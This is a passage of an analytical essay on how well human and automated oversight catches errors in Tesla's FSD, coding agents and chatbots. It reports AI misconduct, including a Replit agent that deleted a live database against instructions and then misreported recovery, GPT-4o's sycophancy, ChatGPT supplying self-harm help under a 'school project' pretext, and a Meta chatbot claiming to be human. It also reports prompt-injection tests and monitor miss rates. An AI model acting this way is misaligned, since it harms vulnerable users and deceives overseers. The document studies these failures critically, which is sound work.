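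The car's own software judged whether the junction was empty, so those conditions could appear to hold when they didn't, even though they look careful and match how many people drive. If the software overlooked a cyclist, the car would roll through, whereas a full stop would have given both the cyclist and the driver more time. The driver was the remaining safeguard, and the filing lists no warning that could have alerted them. At 5.6 mph, a car travels almost four metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might take to react.

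Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars to disable it. The company knew of no crashes. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta, partly because they could still fail to stop completely and did not always follow speed limits, as Fortune (2023) reported.

In October 2025 Tesla released a profile called "Mad Max". In the release note, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Tesla promised higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the existing "Hurry" profile. According to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025), Tesla promoted it for drivers running late, nine days after NHTSA had begun investigating FSD for breaking traffic laws. The agency asked Tesla for information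 and said that the driver is "fully responsible" for obeying those laws, as Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reported. Holding the driver responsible determines who is liable for speeding, but it protects a pedestrian only if the driver notices the danger and brakes.

### Lighter checks on the driver

Tesla uses a camera in the cabin and a sensor in the steering wheel to check that the driver is paying attention. If the driver isn't, the car gives escalating warnings, then slows to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen these checks for Autopilot, its more basic package, after an NHTSA investigation found them too weak. In 2024 Tesla stopped warning FSD drivers about taking their hands off the wheel while the camera showed that they were watching the road. That change was defensible,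 because where drivers are looking is better evidence of attention than whether they have a hand on the wheel.

Texting is harder to defend. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, chief executive Elon Musk called the car "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and said he expected to allow texting within a month or two, after looking at the safety statistics (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). On 4 December, a user remarked that the newest version no longer warned them when they used their phone. Musk replied that it allowed texting "depending on context of surrounding traffic" but did not elaborate (Storyboard18, 2025, *Elon Musk claims new Tesla software permits texting while driving*). Nearly every state bans texting while driving, and the Model Y manual told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot.

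| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Cars may roll through some all-way stops | More assertive |
| January 2022 | Tesla decides to disable rolling stops | Less assertive |
| December 2023 | Recall strengthens Autopilot's attention warnings | Closer supervision |
| 2024 | FSD drops hands-on-wheel warnings for drivers whose eyes are on the road | Lighter supervision |
| October 2025 | "Mad Max" profile adds speed and lane changes | More assertive |
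| December 2025 | Musk says drivers may text in some traffic | Lighter supervision |

Both tightenings came after NHTSA took an interest.

Tesla has also asked European regulators for both kinds of loosening in a single application. In *Article 39*, a page of evidence supporting that application, Tesla asks to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match the surrounding traffic. It also asks to let FSD start manoeuvres such as lane changes even while the car is warning an inattentive driver. Tesla points out that only 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after an attention warning, but that is still almost 13 million lane changes. The percentage also depends on how readily the car warns, so relaxing the checks would lower it even if drivers became less attentive.

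### Can nagging make people less safe?

Tesla has a safety argument for relaxing the checks. In January 2025 Musk told analysts that some drivers switched to manual driving and steered with their knees to read messages without the car beeping at them. He called this "significantly less safe" (Gerut, 2025, *Elon Musk claims full self driving is so advanced*). His claim is plausible. A warning to a driver who is already watching the road is a false alarm, much like phantom braking, and people look for ways to avoid both.

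Whether lighter checks would help depends on how much extra texting they encourage. Suppose a minute of texting carries 10 units of risk in manual driving and 3 with FSD on, while a minute of attentive driving with FSD carries 1. If drivers now switch FSD off for 100 minutes of texting, letting them leave it on would avoid 700 units of risk. But some drivers who had been watching the road would also start to text, and each extra minute would add 2 units. Beyond 350 extra minutes, the change would do more harm than good. Tesla could probably use its logs and cabin cameras to measure how often drivers switch FSD off just before they pick up a phone, and how much more they use their phones after the checks become lighter.

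Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), objected that such systems work by supporting an attentive driver. If the driver's role changes, she told Rogelberg, "all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore". Tesla's own filing supports her point, because in it the company attributes FSD's crash record to the combination of software, driver monitoring and a driver who can take over. Since attentive drivers helped produce that record, it is poor evidence about drivers who are texting.

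### What experiments have found about attention

Reagan and colleagues at IIHS and MIT published a field trial in 2021 in which 20 volunteers each drove a borrowed car for a month. Ten had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. The other ten had a Range Rover that controlled only speed and distance. After a month, the Pilot Assist drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on as when driving manually.

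IIHS then studied Autopilot in a trial reported in 2024, in which 14 people each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, which gives some support to Musk's complaint about nagging. The drivers soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also learned to fit other activities between warnings. Escalated warnings can therefore become less frequent because drivers have learned the timing, even if they are paying no more attention.

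Both trials were small, and neither measured whether drivers could prevent a crash. Victor and colleagues tested that in three test-track experiments published in Human Factors in 2018. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not avoid it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explicitly told some drivers about the system's limits. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking straight at the object.

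Half an hour without an error had apparently persuaded many of the drivers that the car would cope. Some may also have cared less about a bag on a test track than about a person in the street. But the result is still a serious problem for any safeguard that relies on a camera, because a camera can confirm where drivers are looking but not whether they expect to have to act.

Most carmakers' checks don't even reliably keep drivers looking at the road. Of the 14 partial automation systems whose safeguards IIHS rated in March 2024, 11 got a poor rating, including Autopilot and FSD Beta, and none got a good one.

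### How long the driver has

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) opened an investigation of traffic violations under FSD on 7 October 2025. It covers about 2.9 million cars and lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The two most common violations were running a red light and moving into lanes for oncoming traffic. Six of the crashes followed a red-light violation, and in at least some of them the car had first come to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

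NHTSA's main question is whether FSD's unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision", and calling the driver fully responsible does not answer it. Suppose a car stopped at a red light pulls away at 2 metres per second squared, with cross traffic 8 metres ahead. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in time only if the driver notices within about one second of the car starting to move. Reading a text message can easily take longer, so a driver who texts at a red light, which sounds like one of the safer times to do it, would not catch this error in time.

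By early December the count had risen to 80 incidents, made up of 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four media accounts, according to EVMagz. Complaints account for 18 of the 22 additional incidents, and news of the investigation may have prompted some of those complaints. NHTSA sent Tesla further questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), with a reply due by 19 January 2026.

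According to Electrek, the investigation was still open in March 2026, as were inquiries into Tesla's crash reporting and FSD's performance in poor visibility. NHTSA had just moved the visibility inquiry, which covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, to a more advanced stage. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described further deaths in crashes where one of the two systems was reportedly on. The federal records are redacted, so outsiders can't easily tell what the car did or whether its driver could have intervened.

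### Tesla's safety figures

On its European evidence page, Tesla reports that its cars have fewer major collisions with FSD on than when people drive them manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. It puts the reduction at 69 percent on arterial roads, 50 percent on the next class of urban road and 40 percent on local streets.

Tesla acknowledges on the same page that these comparisons do not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. This matters because drivers choose when to use FSD. Suppose the crash rate is 1 in easy conditions and 4 in difficult ones, whether or not FSD is on. If 10 percent of FSD miles and 40 percent of manual miles are difficult, the overall rates are 1.3 and 2.2. FSD would then appear to cut crashes by 41 percent without preventing any. That is about as large as the effect Tesla reports on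 local streets, though the difference in conditions would have to be much larger to produce the 69 percent.

Tesla's public claims have drawn stronger criticism. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, relying largely on a Reuters investigation, wrote to NHTSA about claims that FSD is up to ten times safer than human driving. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), makes four objections:

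- Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag deployed, but compared them with national crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away, many of which are less severe.
- It compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
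- It relied on data that cars transmit automatically, which can fail to arrive after a severe crash.

The first two objections could explain a large difference even if FSD had no effect. The European figures avoid the second because they compare Teslas with Teslas. The third concerns supervision. If FSD heads into danger and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla would not count it as an FSD crash. Probably few crashes happen this way, but in those that do, the driver, who is the remaining safeguard, stepped in and could not prevent the crash.

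None of these figures separates the software's errors from the drivers' corrections. A low crash rate could mean that the software seldom errs or that drivers often correct its mistakes. Lighter supervision would do little harm in the first case but a great deal in the second.

### People approve almost everything

Programmers who supervise coding agents face a similar task. Anthropic initially reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. People who face dozens of requests a day stop reading them, which engineers call approval fatigue.

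A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because an attentive reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. To test whether people were reading, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing harmful could run. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

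Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode's automatic check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89.0 percent. The testers had caught six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so using both would have raised the share caught to only 89.6 percent. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they had little to lose. A programmer guarding a company's live database would probably do better than 13.6 percent. Anthropic, which chose the commands, also wanted to make auto mode the default. Still, the gap is so wide that neither problem seems likely to reverse the result for people who mostly click through the prompts.

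Auto mode can also increase the number of errors the agent makes, because an agent that does more work has more chances to go wrong. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode on. In the planted-error test, the testers let through 910 commands and the automatic check let through 116. At those rates, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions in auto mode before more of them got through than under manual approval.

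That margin shrinks on harder cases. The check missed 17 percent of the 52 real oversteps in Anthropic's earlier test, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

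Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but less decisively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions, so it doesn't measure the overall rate of harm in either mode.

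Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Suppose a tenth of users catch 95 percent of dangerous commands and the rest catch 10 percent. Manual approval then catches 18.5 percent overall, so switching everyone to auto mode, at 89 percent, would be a large improvement on average. But the careful tenth would miss 11 percent instead of 5. They can switch back to manual approval, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

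### Safeguards that don't need anyone's attention

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data, which he later recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

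Unlike the instruction, separation protects the data even if the agent disobeys and the user isn't watching. A sandbox, an isolated space in which an agent can work, does the same for the rest of a computer. The drawbacks, Anthropic notes, are that someone has to configure each new capability and that a task needing access to the network or the wider computer breaks the isolation. Like Uber's lower test speed after Tempe, a sandbox limits the harm from errors that nobody catches.

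Firms can also ask people fewer, more substantial questions. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the user's project without review, since users can inspect and undo those edits. It checks riskier actions automatically and asks the user after blocking three in a row or 20 in a session. People seem to engage more when they have something substantial to consider. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because they see a danger in it.

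### Planting errors before relying on the safeguard

A firm can measure c before release by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch in time. A hundred planted errors give a catch rate accurate to within about ten percentage points, easily enough to distinguish 14 percent from 89 percent.

The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, or at least come after a long run of harmless cases. Wolfe and colleagues reported in Nature in 2005 that people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. A test that plants an error in every fifth request would therefore overstate how reliably the reviewer catches real errors. Airport security services test screeners throughout normal work by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags, so they can also see when screeners'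 attention slips.

The errors also have to be hard enough to test the safeguard. In one evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, outside testers tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models with hostile instructions in external material. None of the attempts succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. A trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, was more informative. Apollo found attacks that the check missed, Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate for seen and unseen attacks combined fell from 12 to 7 percent.

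Testers can plant errors in simulators and on test tracks, but making a car run a red light on a public road to check whether its driver is paying attention would be too dangerous. A fleet's logs already contain real errors. Tesla could search its recordings for every time FSD began to run a red light and count how often the driver braked before reaching the cross traffic. It could then compare drivers who had used FSD for a week with those who had used it for a year, and drivers who were holding a phone with those who weren't.

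The firm can work out in advance what catch rate it needs. If FSD starts to cross an intersection on red 1,000 times a year and the firm will accept ten cars reaching the cross traffic, drivers have to catch 99 percent of these errors. If tests show that drivers catch only 80 percent, 200 cars will reach the cross traffic, and the firm has to fix the software or tighten its checks on drivers before it makes the car any more assertive.

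## Whether the measure of success can see the harm: chatbots, self-harm and companionship

A planted dangerous command makes a good test because everyone agrees the user should have refused it. A conversation with someone in distress is harder to score. Chatbot firms judge many changes by whether people like the answers and keep coming back, but a user may do both while the chatbot is harming them.

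### OpenAI's rules on self-harm

In 2024 OpenAI began publishing a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It replaced a shorter set of guidelines dated July 2022, which Fortune (2023) described. Across these documents, OpenAI moved from telling ChatGPT to refuse towards telling it to keep talking with the user.

| Version | Instruction on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, for example with "I can't answer that" |
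| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources; do not change or quit the conversation; do not encourage or enable self-harm |
| February 2025 | Largely the same, but "never" change or quit the conversation; self-harm comes under risky situations that need extra care, not under disallowed content |
| October 2025 | Also watch for indirect signs of risk, support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming delusions |

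The 2022 rule banned only content that promotes or depicts self-harm, though the lawyers now suing OpenAI read it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. A teenager who writes "I can't go on" has not asked ChatGPT to promote or depict self-harm, so the rule left it unclear how the chatbot should respond to the person most at risk.

The dates are also a weak guide to when ChatGPT's behaviour changed, which may have been well before or after May 2024. OpenAI published the second version five days before it launched GPT-4o, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) describes itself as a first draft that the company had not yet used in that form, although parts came from documents already used in training. Outsiders could find out when the behaviour changed only by sending the same messages to dated copies of the model.

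OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about ways to die. ChatGPT should decline to list any, express concern, point to help such as the 988 crisis line in the United States, and offer to keep listening. Listing methods is a violation, and so is calling the topic uncomfortable and suggesting another. On paper, OpenAI loosened the rule against discussing suicide but kept the ban on helping someone attempt it. That ban protects people only if the model still follows it hundreds of messages into a conversation.

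### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to draft a note. It also alleges that OpenAI abandoned refusals because they shortened conversations, and that it compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that the company relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement", but the family still has to prove this.

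So far, the public evidence of that motive is mostly timing. According to the complaint, Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after the February revision. The new rule could have drawn him in, but he might also have written more under the old one if his crisis was deepening. In an update to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI instead explained the revision in terms of customisation and intellectual freedom, with guardrails against real harm. Internal messages linking refusals to session length would be far better evidence than either the timing or OpenAI's explanation, and the lawsuit may bring some out.

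The complaint is stronger on how OpenAI measured safety. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a test of requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one message at a time, but 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns. Edelson PC infers that the company had relied almost entirely on single-message tests before the launch. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

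Suppose a safeguard holds 99.9 percent of the time, independently for each risky message. Over n messages, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm content. If a safeguard works 99.9 percent of the time and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure across 377 messages is 31 percent. If it works only 99 percent of the time, the chance is 98 percent. If safeguards also weaken as a conversation grows, a per-message score from short tests will understate the danger.

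Those 377 flags are also troubling because they mean that OpenAI's software was detecting the danger, which protects nobody unless it leads to action. According to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people*, ChatGPT includes a separate moderation model that reads conversations and can cut them off, and OpenAI had made it less strict.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, covered by Carrier Management (2025), it said that Raine had reported having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that people ignored his cries for help. OpenAI added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selectively from the chats. Edelson called the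 filing disturbing and objected that it blamed Raine for breaking the terms of use through conversations in which ChatGPT responded as it was programmed to.

His earlier history matters to the legal question of cause, but it is a weaker defence of the rules, since a self-harm rule exists to protect people with such histories. The count of referrals has the same flaw as the single-message test, because it records the good answers and leaves out whatever ChatGPT wrote between them.

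A San Francisco judge combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including this one, at the end of January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The court appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs only in August, so a verdict may be years away.

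State governments have sued too, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They also allege that it set out to increase engagement and dependence, and cite its models' flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence.

### What a refusal can do to someone in crisis

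The Raine family wants ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when someone discusses methods of suicide or self-harm, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. The main clinical objection is that someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may feel rejected by the cut-off and may not tell anyone else.

There is good evidence that asking people about suicide does not give them the idea. In a 2005 trial published in JAMA, Gould and colleagues gave 2,342 high-school students a survey that either did or did not ask about suicide. Students who were asked were no more distressed or suicidal afterwards than those who were not, and those with a past attempt seemed slightly better off. Keeping in touch with people at risk may also protect them. Motto and Bostrom reported in 2001 on 843 patients who had turned down further treatment after a hospital stay for depression or suicidal behaviour.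 Half received short, caring letters over five years, and fewer of them died by suicide in the first two years than patients who received none. Later trials of similar contact have had mixed results.

Evidence about chatbots themselves is thinner. In 2024, Siddals and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for emotional support, and some described a scripted safety response as a rejection at a vulnerable moment. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 30 of them credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Neither study had a comparison group. They make it plausible that refusals cause harm, but they don't measure that harm. The trials of surveys and letters tested wording that clinicians had chosen, whereas a chatbot may improvise replies for months.

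None of this research supports giving out suicide methods. Making the means of suicide harder to obtain is one of the best-supported forms of prevention, which is a reason to withhold such information however warm the conversation. Warmth also has limits. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* notes that ChatGPT could keep a suicidal user talking but could not alert a real person. In the same article, suicide-prevention expert Shelby Rowe says that AI lacks the nuanced understanding to recognise distress and respond properly.

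A chatbot can refuse too much and still be easy to get around. In 2025, McBain and colleagues compared chatbots' answers to questions about suicide and found that Google's Gemini often declined to give even basic statistics. That summer, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them about dangerous behaviour, then supplied harmful plans once they said the request was for a school project, according to Fortune (2025).

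The threshold formula is less useful here than it is for a robotaxi, because a false alarm and a miss can each end in a death. A chatbot can reduce both risks by withholding methods of self-harm, continuing to talk with the person and bringing in a human. OpenAI's written rules already included the first two steps.

### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually candid account of how this happened.

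1. OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
2. It combined this with other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial alone. Together, OpenAI believes, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.
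3. Automated tests looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with everyone else, people liked it.
4. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so their unease was all it had to set against the figures. It went with the figures.
5. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. The model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

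The second step can be illustrated with invented scores. A user describes a rash plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings get a share w of the total weight, training favours flattery when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w,

or when w is more than a third. Below that, adding the ratings does no visible harm to this choice. Above it, the model learns the opposite answer, even though the main signal still prefers honesty.

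An A/B test can miss serious harm to a small group of users, which may be why this one raised no alarm. Suppose 100,000 people tried the new version and 80 percent approved of each answer. If 150 of them (0.15 percent) were in serious distress and all switched from approval to disapproval, approval would fall by 0.15 percentage points. That is less than the standard deviation of the difference between two groups of that size, which is about 0.18 points from chance alone. This also assumes the people at risk disliked the change, when some of them probably found a chatbot that agreed with their worst thoughts very satisfying.

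OpenAI's existing safety tests included questions about suicide, but the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm. Neither kind of test is a good fit for a person talking themselves into a bad decision. People probably noticed the problem with the update because its flattery was so obvious. Users wrote complaints and posted examples of the model's absurdly flattering replies, and OpenAI says it was watching their feedback that weekend. A subtler change with the same effect might have lasted much longer.

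OpenAI said that behaviour problems such as deception or a troubling personality could now block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers' views, run an early trial with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. It also conceded that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

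The update came out two weeks after Raine's death, so it cannot have contributed to it. He had been using an earlier version of GPT-4o, probably much the same one that OpenAI went back to as the safer choice.

### How many people are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of users who showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. The table converts these shares to numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported that month. The last two columns give OpenAI's results for an updated GPT-5.

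| Sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated score, previous and updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% | 50% to 97% |

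These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one in 20 American adults reports in federal surveys having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with 800 million users will reach many such people. The estimates are also rough, because detecting a rare condition produces many false alarms. A detector that caught 90 percent of the 1.2 million and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of everyone else would flag about 1.9 million people, more than 40 percent of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem but does not publish the detector's error rates.

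The improvements look real, since clinicians and automated tests agree on the direction. But both measure how closely answers follow OpenAI's own guidelines, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI also estimates that answers falling short of its guidelines on suicide dropped by 65 percent in real use, but it doesn't say how common they were before. If one at-risk user in ten had been getting such an answer each week, about 42,000 users a week would still get one after the drop.

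The 27 percent in the first row is the most revealing number, although OpenAI chose hard cases for that test, so ordinary conversations went much better. But it had released GPT-5 that August, months after the sycophancy episode, without routinely testing for psychiatric emergencies other than suicide. It said it would add those emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard tests.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult for a limited time when there is a serious concern. A question about medicine doses is more worrying from someone who spoke of wanting to die the day before than from a nursing student. The notes help ChatGPT tell the two apart, so it can be stricter with one without refusing the other. In difficult test cases on self-harm, safe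 responses improved by 50 percent within long conversations and by 39 percent across separate ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails in these cases.

In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. Adding them therefore didn't make these chats noticeably worse for users, but a firm guided only by user preference would have had no reason to build them.

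Most of the tightening followed public pressure. In September 2025, the month after the Raine family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents when a teenager may be in distress. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) promised a feature that would let adults name a trusted person to receive similar notices. The company's October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to people.

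### Companions and time spent

Self-harm is so rare that it barely changes an average, and dependence on a chatbot can raise average use. Suppose 1,000 people each spend 20 minutes a day with a companion app, and ten of them become so attached that they start spending four hours a day. Total daily use rises from 20,000 minutes to 22,200, or 11 percent, which a product team would reasonably call a success.

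Attached users will also defend the product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some people protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. Their distress was a real harm caused by the change. It was also a sign of the reliance that OpenAI would soon try to reduce, and no one could tell the two apart by counting complaints.

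In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, said those passages were mistakes, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. People who had worked on the products told Reuters that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. They said the rules reflected an emphasis on engagement.

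Reuters reported that a flirtatious Meta chatbot assured Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive impairment, that it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and later died. Every message he sent would have counted as engagement, and his death would have appeared in Meta's figures only as an inactive account.

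The reporting prompted a Senate inquiry and a warning letter from 44 attorneys general. Meta then said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built parental controls. The pressure came from outside the company, since the usage data would have given Meta no reason to take either step.

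Character.AI let people talk with invented personalities, and long sessions were its main attraction. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024, sued the company that October, alleging that he had become dependent on one of its characters. A judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, after first limiting it to two hours a day, citing questions from regulators and recent news reports. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle the mother's lawsuit and several others.

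That was a much blunter restriction than anything OpenAI had adopted. It removed the risk to teenagers who gave their real age, but also any comfort they had found in harmless conversations. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company said that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said that minors were less than a tenth of its users, and it also faced legal costs and much larger competitors, so blaming the bankruptcy on either the ban or the deaths would be too simple.

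### Adult content at OpenAI

OpenAI said in May 2024 that it was exploring whether to allow sexual content in "age-appropriate contexts", according to The Hindu. The Verge reported in February 2025 that users had been asking for a "grown-up mode". On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, but had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax the restrictions. He denied that the aim was "usage-maxxing", his term for increasing the time users spend on ChatGPT.

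The company published its distress estimates 13 days later. They show that answers to people in crisis had improved, but also that more than a million people a week show possible signs of unhealthy attachment. A sexual relationship with a chatbot could be a new risk for these people, and the improvement in crisis answers is not evidence about that risk.

Adults can reasonably want this material, and refusing it to all of them restricts people it would not harm. But it was hard to tell who was an adult. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that some of OpenAI's own wellbeing advisers opposed the plan, and that the company's age-prediction system had at one stage misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. Minors misclassified this way would get access to the material, and would be counted in the usage figures as adults and probably as satisfied users.

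OpenAI postponed the launch from December into 2026, then postponed it again. In late March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. This is the only case here in which the objections took effect before the release. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the plan, because it was cutting side projects to concentrate on its main products.

### Grok and the people in the pictures

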